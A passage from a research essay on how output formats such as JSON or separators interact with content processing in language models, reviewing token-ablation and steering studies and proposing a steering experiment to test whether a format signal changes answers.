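Removing part of a model's internal state shows more than observing it, because the result depends on what the model uses. *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025) set the states of selected tokens to zero. In GPT-2's later layers, performance stayed high when almost everything except the full stops and question marks was zeroed, but collapsed when only those tokens were. GPT-2 had evidently gathered the information it needed in the punctuation. Newer models relied on punctuation less. In the DeepSeek model, it was both sufficient and necessary only in the first layer, and in Gemma it was not both in any layer.

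Few-shot templates may work similarly. *Identifying and Analyzing Performance-Critical Tokens in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that information from the content of the solved examples passes into tokens such as those of the template, which then influence the answer. *LLM-Microscope* (2025) found that deleting punctuation and common function words consistently lowered performance, although this also makes a text harder for people to read.

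These results suggest a concrete way that format and content could share computation. If a model stores its reading of a passage in the colon after "Answer", the colon takes part in processing the content, and replacing it could disturb what the model stores. The effect of separators in the earlier experiment with lists of keys and values fits this idea. But removing a token's state is a much more drastic change than replacing a colon with a dash, since the model may store the same information in the dash.

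### Whether a coupling is fixed or trained

A constant bias toward one option explains less of the effect of output formats, because a model answering an open-ended mathematics problem in JSON has no options to favour. The question is where the interference would take place.

Lee and colleagues found almost no loss on mathematics when the model wrote a thinking trace first. The request for JSON is in the prompt from the start, so if it disturbed the model's mathematics in general, it should also disturb the trace. Any interference must therefore arise mainly while the model is reasoning inside the required format. One possible reason is competition for capacity, as *Capacity, Not Format* proposes. Another is that the format changes the text from which the model continues its reasoning.

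Lee and colleagues describe a clear example of a format changing answers by changing the written steps. On logic puzzles, Nemotron 3 Nano's free-form answers began with a table that the model filled in before working through the clues, and early mistakes then spread. Asking for JSON made it reason through the clues in order, which raised its accuracy by 8.4 points. On science questions, the same request lowered its accuracy by 14.1 points. The effect of the format therefore depends on the content. But on the puzzles, the format has its effect through the written steps. A person given a different worksheet might also solve a puzzle differently, so this interaction need not mean that format and content share computation.

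Three newer closed models lost almost no accuracy when asked for a format, which shows that one network can produce both form and content without a substantial loss. The test was hard enough to reveal a loss, since Claude Haiku 4.5 solved only 60.1% of the GPQA questions in free form. Asking it for a format raised that score by 0 to 2.2 points. Because these are averages, some answers could still have changed from right to wrong while others changed from wrong to right.

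Training may have removed the interference, or these models may never have had it. GPT-5.4 nano collapsed under enforced XML but not under enforced JSON, which suggests that training made the difference, because greater general ability should have helped with both. Training can also create a coupling. Dubiński and colleagues linked a pair of arbitrary markers to a persona with 90 examples. If training can both create and remove couplings, evidence of one in LLaMA-2 is a poor guide to whether a current model has it.

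### The experiment that would decide

A decisive experiment would change the internal format signal while leaving the prompt alone:

1. Run many questions in two formats with the same number of tokens, such as one with a colon and one with a dash, and record the states in a middle layer.
2. For each question, subtract the state in format 1 from the state in format 2, and average the differences. What the questions have in common is the change of format, so the average is an estimate of the format signal.
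3. Run new questions in format 1 and add this signal to the states.
4. Check that the change worked. A classifier should now identify the states as format 2, and the model should tend to continue in that format.
5. Compare the margins with those from real prompts in format 1 and format 2.

If the margins stay the same, the format signal doesn't affect the answers, and the flips with real prompts have another cause, such as how the tokenizer splits the text. If all the margins move by the same amount, the format adds a constant bias. If they move by different amounts, and the same answers flip as with real format 2 prompts, then the format signal affects how the model processes the content. Subtracting the signal from format 2 prompts should then undo the flips.

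The researcher has to add the fixed signal early enough for later layers to combine it with the content. A margin is essentially a weighted sum of the numbers in the last state, so adding the signal there would shift every margin by the same amount, whatever the real mechanism. The later layers might also recover the original format from the rest of the prompt, so a result of no change is convincing only if the classifier still identifies format 2 near the end. Adding a random signal of the same size would show how many answers flip from any disturbance of that size.

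Eliasof has already done a similar experiment with content, using pairs of prompts that differed in one answer option. The original option and its replacement had the same number of tokens. Copying only the replacement's states into the original prompt, in the compressed middle layers, made the replacement the model's first choice in about one in ten examples. In 70 of 72 comparisons, copying raised the model's preference for the replacement clearly more than a control did, such as a disturbance of equal size. The same procedure could be applied to format by copying only the separators' states.

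Accuracy alone would be a poor way to score such an experiment, because a constant bias toward one label can look like better reasoning. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) tested a signal that seemed to repair a model's reasoning when added to its internal states. A DeepSeek model went from almost no readable answers to near-perfect accuracy on some tests, but only because the signal made it write a label in the expected form, and that label happened to be the right one. In Llama 3.2 1B, the signal changed every answer from "entailment" to "contradiction", which would have raised accuracy on a test where most of the right answers were "contradiction".
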